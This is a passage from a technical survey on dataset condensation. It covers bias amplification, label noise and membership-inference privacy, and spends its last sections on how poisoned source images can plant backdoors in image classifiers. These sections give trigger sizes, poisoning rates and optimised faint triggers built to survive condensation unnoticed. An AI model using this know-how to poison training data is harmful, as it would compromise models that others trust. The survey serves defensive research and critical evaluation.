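Here $\hat R_D$ measures how flexible the family of models is, $L_D$ limits how quickly the loss can change from one example to another, and $\Gamma_D$ is the greatest distance between two examples of this kind. With 500 marked and 49,500 clean images, the square root is about ten times as large for the marked ones, so a rare flaw is less certain to carry over to new images.

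A large mark can compensate for this. Marked images differ only where the mark does not cover them, so $\Gamma_D$ falls as the mark grows. If the mark covers the whole image, all marked images are identical, and the model has only one input to learn. Chung and colleagues use this to explain why larger marks work better.

$\Gamma_D$ can only be part of the explanation. In the CIFAR-10 tests with 100 condensed images, enlarging the white square from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 pixels raised the attack success rate from 66% to 91%. But $\Gamma_D$ should hardly change, because the larger square still covers less than 2% of the image. The larger square may also reduce the conflict between marked and clean images, as in the two-image example.

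#### Limits of the theory

The three parts are a useful list of reasons a flaw might not survive, but they cannot always predict whether a particular flaw will survive, because they only give upper limits on the error. A low limit shows that the model has learned the flaw, but if the limit is high, the model may or may not have learned it.

In practice, the limits can be very high. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, kernel models trained on 100 condensed images correctly classified about 42% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Since each mistake has a loss of at least 0.5, a similar error rate on the source data would mean an average loss of at least 0.29. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the limit for the marked images would be about 29, which is much too high for us to conclude anything about the backdoor.

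The main inequality also needs a correction. It holds when $\lambda$ is zero, but for larger values the right-hand side generally needs an extra factor of 2. For example, if $f_T$ misses a label by 0.5 and $f_S$ misses $f_T$ by another 0.5 in the same direction, the total error is 1. The square of that total is also 1, but the squares of the two errors add up to only 0.5. The extra factor loosens the limits but doesn't change what the three parts mean.

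The theory applies only to kernel regression with squared loss. Most downstream models are neural networks trained with cross-entropy, and distribution matching does not use a trained model's predictions. Chung and colleagues also tested their triggers with distribution matching, and the attacks succeeded about 76% to 77% of the time. The triggers can therefore work outside KIP, but the experiment did not measure the three losses, so it does not show that the theory explains the result.

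## Do bias, wrong labels and private records survive condensation?

Bias in the source data usually survives condensation, and a model trained on the condensed set can end up more biased than one trained on the full data. Random label errors mostly disappear, but labels that systematically confuse two classes tend to persist. A single private record normally has little influence on the condensed set, though ordinary condensation gives no guarantee of this and can expose records in very small classes. The evidence comes almost entirely from small image benchmarks, and in most of them the researchers added the flaw themselves.

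### Bias towards colours and backgrounds

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, tested condensation on three datasets with built-in biases. In Colored MNIST, most images of a digit share a colour, so most zeros might be red. Background Fashion-MNIST places each type of clothing in front of a typical scene, such as T-shirts in a bamboo forest. Corrupted CIFAR-10 gives each class its own kind of image damage, such as Gaussian noise or motion blur. In the main experiment, 95% of the source images followed the pattern. The test images had no such pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

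Cui and colleagues condensed a biased and an unbiased version of each dataset to ten images per class and compared the resulting models. On Colored MNIST, the bias lowered accuracy by about 4 points for a model trained on the full data, but by more than 50 points after condensation by DSA, distribution matching or trajectory matching. Background bias also lowered accuracy more after condensation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the bias lowered accuracy less after condensation than in ordinary training. They conclude that condensation amplifies colour and background bias and suppresses corruption bias, perhaps because noise cancels out when the procedure blends many images.

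Simple averaging supports part of this explanation. If each of 5,000 images has its own independent noise, the noise in their mean is $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 1/71, as strong. A red tint is the same in every image, so averaging leaves it at full strength. But Corrupted CIFAR-10 also includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are as uniform as a tint, and the reported accuracies combine all the types of damage. The drop may also be smaller because a model trained on ten images per class is inaccurate to begin with, so it has less accuracy to lose.

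The table shows percentage accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST test images when 5% of the source images break the colour pattern. Each column is for a different number of images per class.

| Training images | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 19.9 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Distribution matching | 25.3 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| DSA | 25.9 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| Trajectory matching | 29.2 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
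| Distribution matching, reweighted | 32.2 | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| DSA, reweighted | 32.6 | 91.9 | 94.0 |

Random real images also did badly, so having few images causes much of the damage. The full dataset of 60,000 digits contains about 3,000 images that break the pattern, enough for a network to learn that colour is unreliable. Among ten random images of one digit, the chance that none breaks the pattern is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

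Size does not explain everything. With 50 images per class, that chance falls to 8%, yet distribution matching reached only 23.8%, slightly less than random images did. DSA did much better at this size, while trajectory matching did best with ten images per class.

The reweighted rows show a remedy that also tests the cause. If the majority's share of the class mean is the problem, giving rare images more weight should help. Cui and colleagues first train a network whose features are sensitive to the bias. They then estimate how crowded the area around each image is:

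$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K\big(\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_i)\|\big),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the features and the Gaussian function $K$ is large for nearby images. Images in sparse areas get larger weights, and the weighted mean replaces the ordinary mean as the target. The owner does not need to know which images are biased. With 50 images per class, this raised distribution matching's accuracy from 23.8% to 91.5%.

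The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Background Fashion-MNIST with 50 images per class, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 65.0%. On BFFHQ, a dataset of real faces in which age is the label and gender is the bias, it rose only from 63.9% to 65.6%. Just 0.5% of those faces break the link between age and gender. The method might also give mislabelled images more influence, because they too are rare within their class.

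Correcting the bias after condensation worked less well. SelecMix, a training method designed to resist bias, raised accuracy on the 50-image condensed set from 23.8% to 53.7%. Cui and colleagues found that the condensed set contained no digit in an unusual colour, so SelecMix had no counterexamples to learn from.

### Why the class mean favours the larger group

Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, explain why a class mean can represent some demographic groups poorly. Let group $a$ make up a share $\pi_a$ of a class and have mean features $\mu_a$. Distribution matching moves the synthetic mean towards

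$$s^*=\sum_a\pi_a\mu_a,$$

so the distance left between group $a$ and the condensed set is

$$\|\mu_a-s^*\|=\Big\|\sum_{b\neq a}\pi_b(\mu_a-\mu_b)\Big\|.$$

Suppose a class has a majority group with 90% of the images and a minority group with 10%, and the two groups' means are a distance $d$ apart. The synthetic mean ends up $0.1d$ from the majority mean and $0.9d$ from the minority mean. The matching loss is zero at that point, so further training doesn't move the synthetic mean closer to the minority. The harm depends on the sizes of the groups and the distance between them.

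Moslemi and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest gap in the model's accuracy between groups within the same class. If the model correctly classifies 90% of colour photographs of ships but 70% of grey ones, the largest gap is at least 20 points. They varied imbalance and separation separately on a version of CIFAR-10 with colour and grey images, and found that each affected the gap. They report that condensation amplifies whatever bias the source data contain. The mixed visual styles that Choi and colleagues studied cause a similar problem.

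Drawing the same number of real images from each group removes the effect of group size, but some groups may still lose out. Suppose three groups have means of 0, 1 and 5 on a single feature. Their equal average is 2, which is only 1 or 2 units from the first two groups but 3 from the third. Moslemi and colleagues therefore propose a method called COBRA, which uses a different target, the barycentre. This is the point $m$ that minimises the total distance to the group means, with every group counted equally:

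$$m^*=\arg\min_m\sum_a d(\mu_a,m).$$

COBRA reportedly reduces unfairness when used with several condensation methods. Under a condition on where the groups lie, it provably never increases the distance to the worst-represented group.

However, the proof uses squared distance, which makes the barycentre the equal average of the group means. In the example, that average is still 2, the same target that equal sampling gives. With ordinary distance, the barycentre is 1, so the third group is 4 units away instead of 3. COBRA corrects for group size, but its advantage over equal sampling depends on the choice of distance, and an isolated group may still do worst. COBRA also needs a group label for every source image, unlike Cui and colleagues' reweighting.

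### Wrong labels

Losing rare content can be useful when that content is wrong. In *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added label errors to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then condensed the data with DANCE, DATM and RCIG. RCIG is a version of the original nested approach that replaces part of the training with a formula. For comparison, they trained a model on the full dataset with the same errors.

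In the first experiment, each label had a fixed chance of changing to any other class. On CIFAR-10 with 60% or 80% of the labels wrong, training on one condensed image per class produced a better model than training on the full data. With 20% wrong, fewer than 50 condensed images per class were enough to outperform the full data.

The second experiment changed labels in a consistent direction. It relabeled some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses, and it swapped labels between cats and dogs. Models trained on most of the condensed sets now performed worse than models trained on the full data. Only DATM matched the full data at error rates of 20% and 40%, and only when its condensed set was large enough.

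Class means help explain the difference. Take ten classes of equal size, and suppose a share $\tau$ of the labels in each class changes at random, spread evenly over the other nine. If $\mu_c$ is the true mean of class $c$ and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all classes, the images now labelled $c$ have mean

$$\tilde\mu_c=(1-\tau)\mu_c+\frac{\tau}{9}\sum_{j\neq c}\mu_j=k\mu_c+(1-k)\bar\mu,\qquad k=1-\frac{10}{9}\tau.$$

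Every class mean moves towards the overall mean by the same proportion. With 40% of the labels wrong, $k$ is about 0.56, so the distance between any two class means falls to 56% of its original value. The means keep their relative positions, and a classifier can still learn from the remaining differences. Those differences disappear only when 90% of the labels are wrong, as they would be if labels were assigned at random.

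Systematic label errors change how the class means are arranged. If 2,000 of the 5,000 birds are labelled "airplane", the mean of the airplane class moves two sevenths of the way towards the birds, while the mean of the remaining birds stays the same. A classifier that chooses the nearest class mean would then have its boundary too close to the birds and would classify some of them as airplanes. If 40% of cats and dogs swap labels, the distance between those two means falls to 20% of its original value, compared with 56% for random errors at the same rate. Collecting more data with the same errors would not correct these shifts.

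DATM and RCIG do not match class means, so this calculation is only part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues also point out that networks memorise individual wrong labels late in training. According to research that Liu and Du cite, condensed data mostly capture early training, so they should leave out many random errors. But networks can learn a consistent confusion between birds and airplanes early, because it is a common pattern.

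Human labeling errors fall somewhere in between. CIFAR-10N contains labels from three people for every CIFAR-10 training image. When Cheng and colleagues chose a wrong human label whenever an image had one, about 40% of the labels were wrong, and all three condensation methods did well. On CIFAR-100N, with a similar error rate, fewer than ten condensed images per class trained a better model than the full data. When they used the majority vote on CIFAR-10N, only about 9% of the labels were wrong, and the methods struggled to match the full data. Condensation removes useful detail along with the errors, so it helps only if the errors do more damage than losing that detail.

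The comparison also favours condensation, because a model trained in the ordinary way on a noisy dataset eventually memorises the wrong labels. Beating such a model does not show that condensation works better than stopping training early or using a method designed for noisy labels.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that condensation can reveal the error rate. If a condensed set matches the accuracy of the full data, they propose that with high probability

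$$\tau\ge1-\frac{C\cdot\mathrm{IPC}}{|T|},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and IPC is the number of images per class. Their own results contradict this. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, fewer than 50 images per class outperformed the full data, so the formula would put the error rate at 99% or more.

Condensation may also lose correct but unusual examples, such as those from rare classes, though the researchers who suggested this did not test it. If so, the filtering that removes a mislabelled photograph could also remove a correctly labelled one from a minority group. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) drew on research into noisy labels to combine trajectory matching with reweighting and targets inspired by a teacher model.

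### The case for privacy

A common test of privacy is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a certain record was in the source data. Membership alone can be sensitive, because it reveals a diagnosis if the source data come from patients with a certain disease. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is below a threshold, since models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. In a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many models with and without the record and checks which group the target model resembles more.

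Dong and colleagues argue that condensation protects against such attacks because one source image hardly changes the class mean. Their main theorem compares two condensed sets, one made with a certain record and one without it. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability distributions of the weights of models trained on the two sets. The theorem states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=O\!\left(\frac{|S|}{|T|}\right),$$

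where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. The theorem concerns distribution matching of a single class and rests on several assumptions:

- The features are linear, the source images span only part of the space of possible images, and condensation reaches the minimum of its loss.
- The record is not one of the starting images, and the condensed set is much smaller than the source data.
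- The images have limited length, and the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two images.
- Training chooses weights $\theta$ at random, with probability proportional to $\exp\big(-\sum_i\ell(\theta,x_i)\big)$.

A short calculation shows where the ratio comes from. If no two source images are more than $\Delta$ apart, removing one shifts the class mean, and so every synthetic image, by at most $\Delta/|T|$. The loss on each synthetic image then changes by at most $L\Delta/|T|$, and the total over the condensed set by at most $L\Delta|S|/|T|$. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 can change by the same factor, which gives

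$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le 2L\Delta\,\frac{|S|}{|T|}.$$

For 50 condensed images from a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, the ratio of condensed to source images is 0.01. But two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can be up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ apart, so the limit is about $1.1L$, which is small only if $L$ is small. The theorem describes how the leak shrinks as the source data grow, not how large it is for a given dataset.

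Dong and colleagues also attacked models trained on condensed data. They used half of each dataset as source data and kept the other half as non-members. They measured the attack's advantage, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. On CIFAR-10, with a condensed set 1% the size of the source data and started from random noise, the advantage was 1.06% for distribution matching and 1.27% for DSA. Neither differed clearly from zero, and another attack, LiRA, also did little better than guessing.

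Real starting images were much easier to identify. When Dong and colleagues tried to tell them apart from other source images, the advantage was 64.2% for distribution matching and 56.6% for DSA, compared with 92.8% for models trained directly on random real images. But on Fashion-MNIST, condensation raised the advantage, from 21.0% for real images to 83.7% for distribution matching.

### The rebuttal

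Carlini and colleagues dispute both the experiments and the theory. They note that the 92.8% for real images and the 1.06% for condensed ones came from different tests. The 92.8% came from comparing the few images selected for training with an equal number of others, while the 1.06% came from testing the entire dataset. When they tested a random 1% subset on the entire dataset, the advantage was only 1.6%, so the condensed set was not measurably more private than discarding 99% of the images. An average over the whole dataset can also be low even when the few selected images are exposed.

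They also compared condensation with differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $T$ and $T'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$P[M(T)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(T')\in E]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The usual way to train such a model is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. With the same small network and $\varepsilon=8$, DP-SGD reached 61% accuracy and an attack advantage of 2.8%, compared with 59% and 1.06% for distribution matching. Earlier studies used other approaches and reached 64% and 66% accuracy with $\varepsilon=2$ and an attack advantage below 0.8%. With much less noise, the small network reached 77% accuracy and an advantage of 3.0%, but $\varepsilon$ was above 5,000, which amounts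 to no formal guarantee.

Carlini and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that distribution matching is never better than DP-SGD on any measure. The measured advantage for distribution matching was lower than for either of their own DP-SGD models, although the difference was within the margin of error. DP-SGD also produces a single model, while a condensed set lets other people train their own. Even so, the comparison undermines the claim that condensation provides "privacy for free".

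Dong and colleagues had also estimated a privacy level ($\varepsilon$) of 2.30 from the rates at which LiRA correctly and incorrectly guessed "member", and compared it with the guarantees of differentially private image generators. On Fashion-MNIST, models trained on their condensed images reached up to 86.1% accuracy, against 70.9% for the best such generator at $\varepsilon=10$. But an attack can only give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, because a better attack might find a larger leak, while a formal guarantee covers every possible attack.

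An average can hide large differences between people, too. Carlini and colleagues explain that even when the estimate for a whole dataset is 0.2, some members of an identifiable tenth of it could be certain to be exposed. To demonstrate a bad case, they removed all but one image from a CIFAR-10 class in one dataset, and all but two in another. They condensed both many times with distribution matching, starting from random noise, and trained models on the results. An attacker could tell which dataset a model came from 100% of the time. This fits Dong and colleagues' own theory, in which each record's influence grows as its class gets smaller. People with a rare disease could form such a small class.

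The last objection is to the assumption about how training chooses weights. Carlini and colleagues observe that the assumed rule is the exponential mechanism, a standard technique for differential privacy. If the loss has a limited range, any model chosen this way has some formal privacy protection, whether or not anyone condensed the data. Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by the randomness of ordinary training, but that randomness does not generally follow that rule.

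### Attacks on the condensed set itself

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, argue that newer condensed sets reveal more because they record how a network's weights changed during training. Their attacker downloads a condensed set, trains a model on it, and uses the way the loss falls to infer the condensation method and network design the owner used. The attacker then trains a copy with the same design and uses its internal outputs, along with similar public data, to guess which records were in the source. Finally, the attacker uses a diffusion model to try to recreate source images.

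Chen and colleagues report success at all three stages, but their test for recreated images is weak. They count an image as a source image if a model trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, so a realistic picture of a different frog could pass. They also measure the distance to the nearest real images, which is a better test of similarity but does not prove that the attacker recovered a particular photograph. The membership attack more directly challenges Dong and colleagues, whose theorem covers only distribution matching.

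Mixing synthetic and real images may create another privacy risk. In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one real image for every four from a text-to-image generator. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an attack identified 21.2% of the real training images, up from 12% without synthetic data, when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of images not used in training. They argue that the real images become unusual in the mixture, so the model memorises them more. They did not test condensed images, but the same risk might arise in continual learning, which also mixes stored synthetic images with new real ones.

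### Differentially private condensation

A formal privacy guarantee requires adding noise during condensation. One of the two methods in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) computes the mean features of the source data once, adds noise, and matches the synthetic images to the noisy mean. The matching can run for any number of steps without weakening the guarantee, because it never uses the source data again. The original form of distribution matching would need changes to work this way, since it computes new means from the source data in every round.

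The amount of noise needed for privacy depends on the size of the class. If each list of features has length at most $C$, replacing one record changes the mean of $n$ records by at most $2C/n$. This is $0.0004C$ for a class of 5,000 and $0.04C$ for a class of 50, so the smaller class needs 100 times as much noise for the same protection. Protecting privacy can therefore reduce fairness, because the noise does the most harm to groups that already have few examples.

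The other approach modifies gradient matching by limiting the length of each source example's gradient, averaging the gradients and adding noise to the average. Each step uses the source data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. But once the condensed set is finished, people can train any number of models on it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

*Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) adapts the idea to medical prediction models that do not have ordinary gradients. It estimates how the loss changes with each synthetic record, limits the length of that estimate $g_i$,

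$$g_i^{\text{clip}}=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right),$$

and adds noise. The noise level varies from a quarter of a base level to twice that level, so that the noise does not drown out the signal. This helps accuracy, but a noise level chosen by looking at the gradients can itself reveal something about the source data, and the privacy calculation has to include that.

*DP-GENG* (2025) and *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (2025) present methods intended to reduce the accuracy lost to the noise. *DP-GENG* guides condensation with data from a differentially private generator.

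### One record compared with many that agree

Even a strong privacy guarantee for each person does not limit how much information about a group ends up in a condensed set. In the earlier example of 500 marked images, each image alone changed almost nothing, but together they had a measurable effect. Records of people who share an unusual feature can also have a combined effect, without revealing who any of those people are.

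Differential privacy formalizes the same limit. With $\delta=0$, replacing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and replacing $k$ records by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is about 1.1 for one record and $e^{50}$ for 500, which is too large to be a useful bound in practice.

Privacy protection is designed to keep what records have in common, because a dataset without those shared patterns would be useless for training. It is therefore not a reliable way to remove a bias, a systematic labelling error or a mark that an attacker has put on many images.

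## How few poisoned source images can plant a backdoor?

An attacker who marks 1% of the source images can sometimes plant a backdoor that survives condensation, but the backdoor failed in most tests at this rate. Attacks did better with a higher poisoning rate, a larger trigger, or a trigger designed to survive condensation. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests of older condensation methods on small images.

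Here the attacker can change source images and their labels but can't influence what happens afterwards. For example, he might contribute pictures to a public collection that an honest company later condenses.

### Marking 1% of the images

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, an attack they call NAIVEATTACK. The attack leaves the condensation method unchanged, so anyone able to edit the source data could carry it out, although they present the attacker as a dishonest condensation service. They pasted a white 2-by-2-pixel square into the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images (500 for CIFAR-10 and about 730 for SVHN) and changed their labels to the target class.

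They then condensed the data to ten images per class with either the original nested method or gradient matching. They tried both methods with two networks, a small convolutional one and the older AlexNet, on four ten-class datasets. One of these, STL-10, contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The downstream model always had the same design as the network used for condensation.

The table shows the average attack success rate, in per cent, over ten runs. In each cell, the first number is for the 2 by 2 square and the second is for a 4 by 4 square. Models trained on clean condensed sets scored between 4.2% and 12.0%, so a result near 10% means the attack failed.

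| Method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, AlexNet | 10.3 → 92.9 | 69.2 → 80.9 | 12.3 → 15.4 | 79.7 → 85.7 |
| Nested, small network | 12.6 → 56.0 | 10.5 → 16.7 | 13.6 → 13.9 | 71.2 → 77.1 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 11.8 → 12.4 | 13.3 → 16.0 | 9.8 → 15.4 | 33.3 → 47.5 |
| Gradient matching, small network | 10.2 → 11.0 | 11.3 → 12.0 | 9.3 → 13.6 | 43.0 → 76.9 |

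With the smaller square, the attack clearly succeeded in three of the 16 combinations, all using the nested method. Gradient matching on SVHN gave intermediate results that varied widely from run to run. In the other eleven combinations, the success rate was between 9.3% and 13.6%, about what a model without a backdoor would score.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack where it worked. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet reached 64.6% clean accuracy when trained on the poisoned condensed set and 64.9% when trained on a clean one.

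The attack did even worse on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate is about 1% for a model without a backdoor. With gradient matching, the rate was 0.6% for the small network and 0.7% for AlexNet. With the nested method, it was 1.1% for the small network and 12.8% for AlexNet, the only result clearly above chance.

### The marked share of the target class

A poisoning rate of 1% understates how much of the target class the attacker alters. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, it put the trigger on 9.2% of the airplane class. In general, if an attacker marks a share $p$ of all images, spread evenly over $C$ classes of equal size, the marked share of the target class is

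$$q=\frac{pC}{1+p(C-1)}.$$

The next table applies this formula to CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Marked images | Marked share of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 34% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 53% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 91% |

Putting the trigger on a large share of the target class is not enough by itself for the attack to work. In CIFAR-100, marking 1% of the images puts the trigger on half of the target class, a larger share than in CIFAR-10, yet the attack worked no better there and failed in three of four settings.

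Gradient matching may have appeared to resist the attack partly because its condensed sets were poor. Even without poison, its CIFAR-100 sets produced models with only 20% to 22% accuracy, and a model that has learned little from its training images may not learn the trigger either. The CIFAR-10 sets may also have been poor. The small network reached 31.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in NAIVEATTACK, whereas Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen had reported 44.9% for gradient matching with the same number of images.

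On CIFAR-10, gradient matching passed on the backdoor less well than the nested method did. This was unexpected, because the last-layer calculation for gradient matching suggested that relabelled images would have extra influence, which should have helped the attacker. Longer condensation did not strengthen the backdoor. With gradient matching and the small network, clean accuracy rose from 25.4% to 32.0% during condensation, but the attack's success rate stayed around 10%.

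### Higher rates and larger condensed sets

Liu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. In most settings, NAIVEATTACK became more successful as the rate rose above 5%. On STL-10, with the nested method and AlexNet, the success rate stayed between 13.6% and 17.5% for poisoning rates up to 5%, began to climb at 10%, and eventually reached 99.0%. By the formula above, marked images also become the majority of the target class at roughly 10%, but one example does not establish a general threshold.

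An attacker who marks 10% of CIFAR-10 must alter 5,000 photographs and relabel most of them as airplanes. Anyone who looked through the airplane class would find nearly as many frogs, ships and other things as real airplanes. Clean accuracy also tended to fall as the poisoning rate rose, which gives the honest party another chance to notice the attack.

The number of marked images may matter as well as their share. Attacks were generally weaker when Liu and colleagues condensed only a fifth of the source data and kept the rate at 1%, which for CIFAR-10 meant 100 marked images instead of 500. This fits the theory that a model generalises less reliably from few marked examples, but the experiment also reduced the number of clean images, so it does not separate the effects of the two reductions.

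A larger condensed set sometimes made the attack much more successful. For gradient matching on SVHN, increasing the set from 10 to 50 images per class raised the success rate from 33.3% to 76.3% with AlexNet and from 43.0% to 85.1% with the small network. On CIFAR-10, the success rate for gradient matching with 50 images per class was still only 15.1% with AlexNet and 11.7% with the small network.

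Enlarging the trigger took the attacker less effort than marking more images. A 4 by 4 square covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels, yet on Fashion-MNIST it raised the success rate for the nested method with AlexNet from 10.3% to 92.9%. The larger trigger barely changed the success rate on STL-10, or for gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

Larger squares usually lower clean accuracy. In the Fashion-MNIST example, it fell from 86.7% to 80.9%. Across all their tests, Liu and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.37 on average) between trigger size and clean accuracy.

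### Larger triggers with kernel condensation

Chung and colleagues found that poisoning only slightly reduced clean accuracy when they condensed data with KIP. Their simple-trigger attack uses a white square, which they varied from 2 by 2 pixels to the full 32 by 32. With CIFAR-10 condensed to 100 images, a kernel model had 42.6% clean accuracy without poison and between 41.5% and 41.8% with it, whatever the size of the square.

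KIP optimises the images for the kernel model. Chung and colleagues also trained a ResNet on condensed sets of the same kind, which is closer to what a customer would do. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for CIFAR-10 condensed to 100 and to 500 images.

| Size of the square | Kernel model, 100 | ResNet, 100 | Kernel model, 500 | ResNet, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 65.7 | 14.0 | 82.4 | 25.7 |
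| 4 × 4 | 90.6 | 25.3 | 92.9 | 31.1 |
| 8 × 8 | 98.3 | 13.4 | 98.2 | 51.7 |
| 16 × 16 | 99.9 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 85.7 |
| 32 × 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 100 condensed images, square triggers of up to 8 by 8 pixels mostly failed on the ResNet, although they had worked well on the kernel model. The ResNet also learned the ordinary task badly, with a clean accuracy of 23% to 29%. Much of what KIP puts into its images is specific to the kernel, and a small trigger seems to be among the first things to be lost when another kind of model is used.

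The full-size square replaces the whole picture, so all marked images are identical, and in any single run the attack either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. The square is no use to an attacker who wants a model to misread an actual photograph, so its success is less alarming than it looks. The 16 by 16 square is more informative because it covers only a quarter of the picture.

Chung and colleagues repeated the test on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The kernel model's results resembled those on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet, a larger condensed set made small triggers less effective. The 8 by 8 square succeeded 47.5% of the time with 430 condensed images but only 8.1% of the time with 2,150, while clean accuracy rose from 39% to 73%.

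Further tests with other downstream networks are hard to interpret. A three-layer convolutional network reportedly reached 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 500 condensed images, but when Chung and colleagues trained one on the full poisoned dataset, it reached only 70.0%. The 96.0% figure probably does not measure accuracy on the ordinary test set, so the attack success rates reported with it, which range from 19% to 100% across networks and triggers, may also be unreliable.

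The white square also worked as a trigger in both standard applications of condensed data. In architecture search with 50 images per class, it succeeded every time, and clean accuracy was 37.5%. In continual learning it also succeeded every time, but clean accuracy was only 13.9%, too low for anyone to use the model, since guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

### The missing poisoning rate

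These success rates do not show that a few poisoned images are enough. Chung and colleagues observe that an attacker usually wants far fewer marked images than clean ones, but they give no poisoning rate for their experiments. Their printed procedure makes a marked copy of every clean image, and each step of condensation then draws one batch of clean images and one of marked images. They list a mixing ratio among the settings but don't give its value. If the two batches are the same size, as the printed steps suggest, half the images used to create the condensed set carry the trigger.

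This could explain why a 2 by 2 square worked so much better here than in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues. In the inequality for kernel models, the factor $N/N_D$ that loosens the limit for marked images is 100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only 2 at 50%. At the 50% rate, a condensed set that fits the source data well on average must also fit the marked images fairly well.

In another respect, their procedure may understate the danger, because it starts the condensed set from randomly chosen clean images. An honest party could not do this without knowing which images the attacker had marked. Distribution matching normally starts from random source images, and in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, there was a 62% chance that at least one of the ten starting airplanes carried the mark. With 50 images per class, the chance rises to about 99%.

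A few starting images marked with the trigger may not be enough to plant a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues put the trigger on one image in a finished condensed set of 100, the attack succeeded only 15.2% of the time.

### Triggers designed to survive condensation

A white square is an arbitrary choice, and an attacker may be able to find a better pattern. Chung and colleagues' second attack, relax-trigger, spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. Each pixel's new value is 70% original and 30% pattern, so the photograph remains visible.

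They choose the pattern by optimisation, using two of the three losses in their theory. They look for a pattern that causes little conflict between marked and clean images, and that a condensed set made from clean data could already represent well. They keep that condensed set fixed during the search, which avoids a nested optimisation problem and makes the search much faster than DOORPING, an attack that keeps changing its trigger during condensation. The attacker does not have to control the real condensation, but does need similar data and a good idea of the method the honest party will use.

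With CIFAR-10 condensed to 100 images, a plain white overlay of the same transparency succeeded 75.9% of the time on the kernel model, and the optimised pattern succeeded every time. On GTSRB with 430 images, the optimised pattern raised the success rate from 62.7% to 95.3%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the optimised pattern on both datasets.

The advantage partly carried over to a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the optimised pattern succeeded 42.1% of the time with 100 condensed images and 90.9% with 500. On GTSRB, it succeeded 69.1% of the time with 430 images and 65.3% with 2,150. These rates are well above those for small white squares, but as with simple-trigger, the poisoning rate is unknown.

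Li, Zhu and Le describe a more recent attack, PulsePoison, for an attacker who can change only the source data. In the *International Journal of Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that earlier attacks of this kind often fail because condensation removes the trigger or makes it obvious. PulsePoison adds a pattern of noise to the brightness of clean images. In the abstract, they claim high attack success on standard benchmarks with little effect on ordinary accuracy, but give neither a success rate nor a poisoning rate. Independent tests would be needed to tell whether it works with fewer images than NAIVEATTACK.

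A calculation for the linear case shows why a faint pattern can outlast a small bright one. Suppose a white square changes four pixels by 1, while a faint pattern changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.1. If 9.2% of the airplane class is marked, matching the class mean leaves changes of 0.092 and 0.0092 per pixel. A linear classifier can add up the evidence from every pixel, so the total strength of each mark is its length:

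$$0.092\sqrt4\approx0.18,\qquad 0.0092\sqrt{1024}\approx0.29.$$

The faint pattern is the stronger signal overall, even though it changes each pixel only a tenth as much. In the condensed images it would shift brightness by about two levels out of 255, which a person probably wouldn't notice.

### Distribution matching and ImageNet

There is less evidence on distribution matching. In the test mentioned earlier, Chung and colleagues' triggers succeeded about 76% to 77% of the time. The source data were CIFAR-10, and the downstream model was a plain network without convolutions, with clean accuracy between 36% and 37%.

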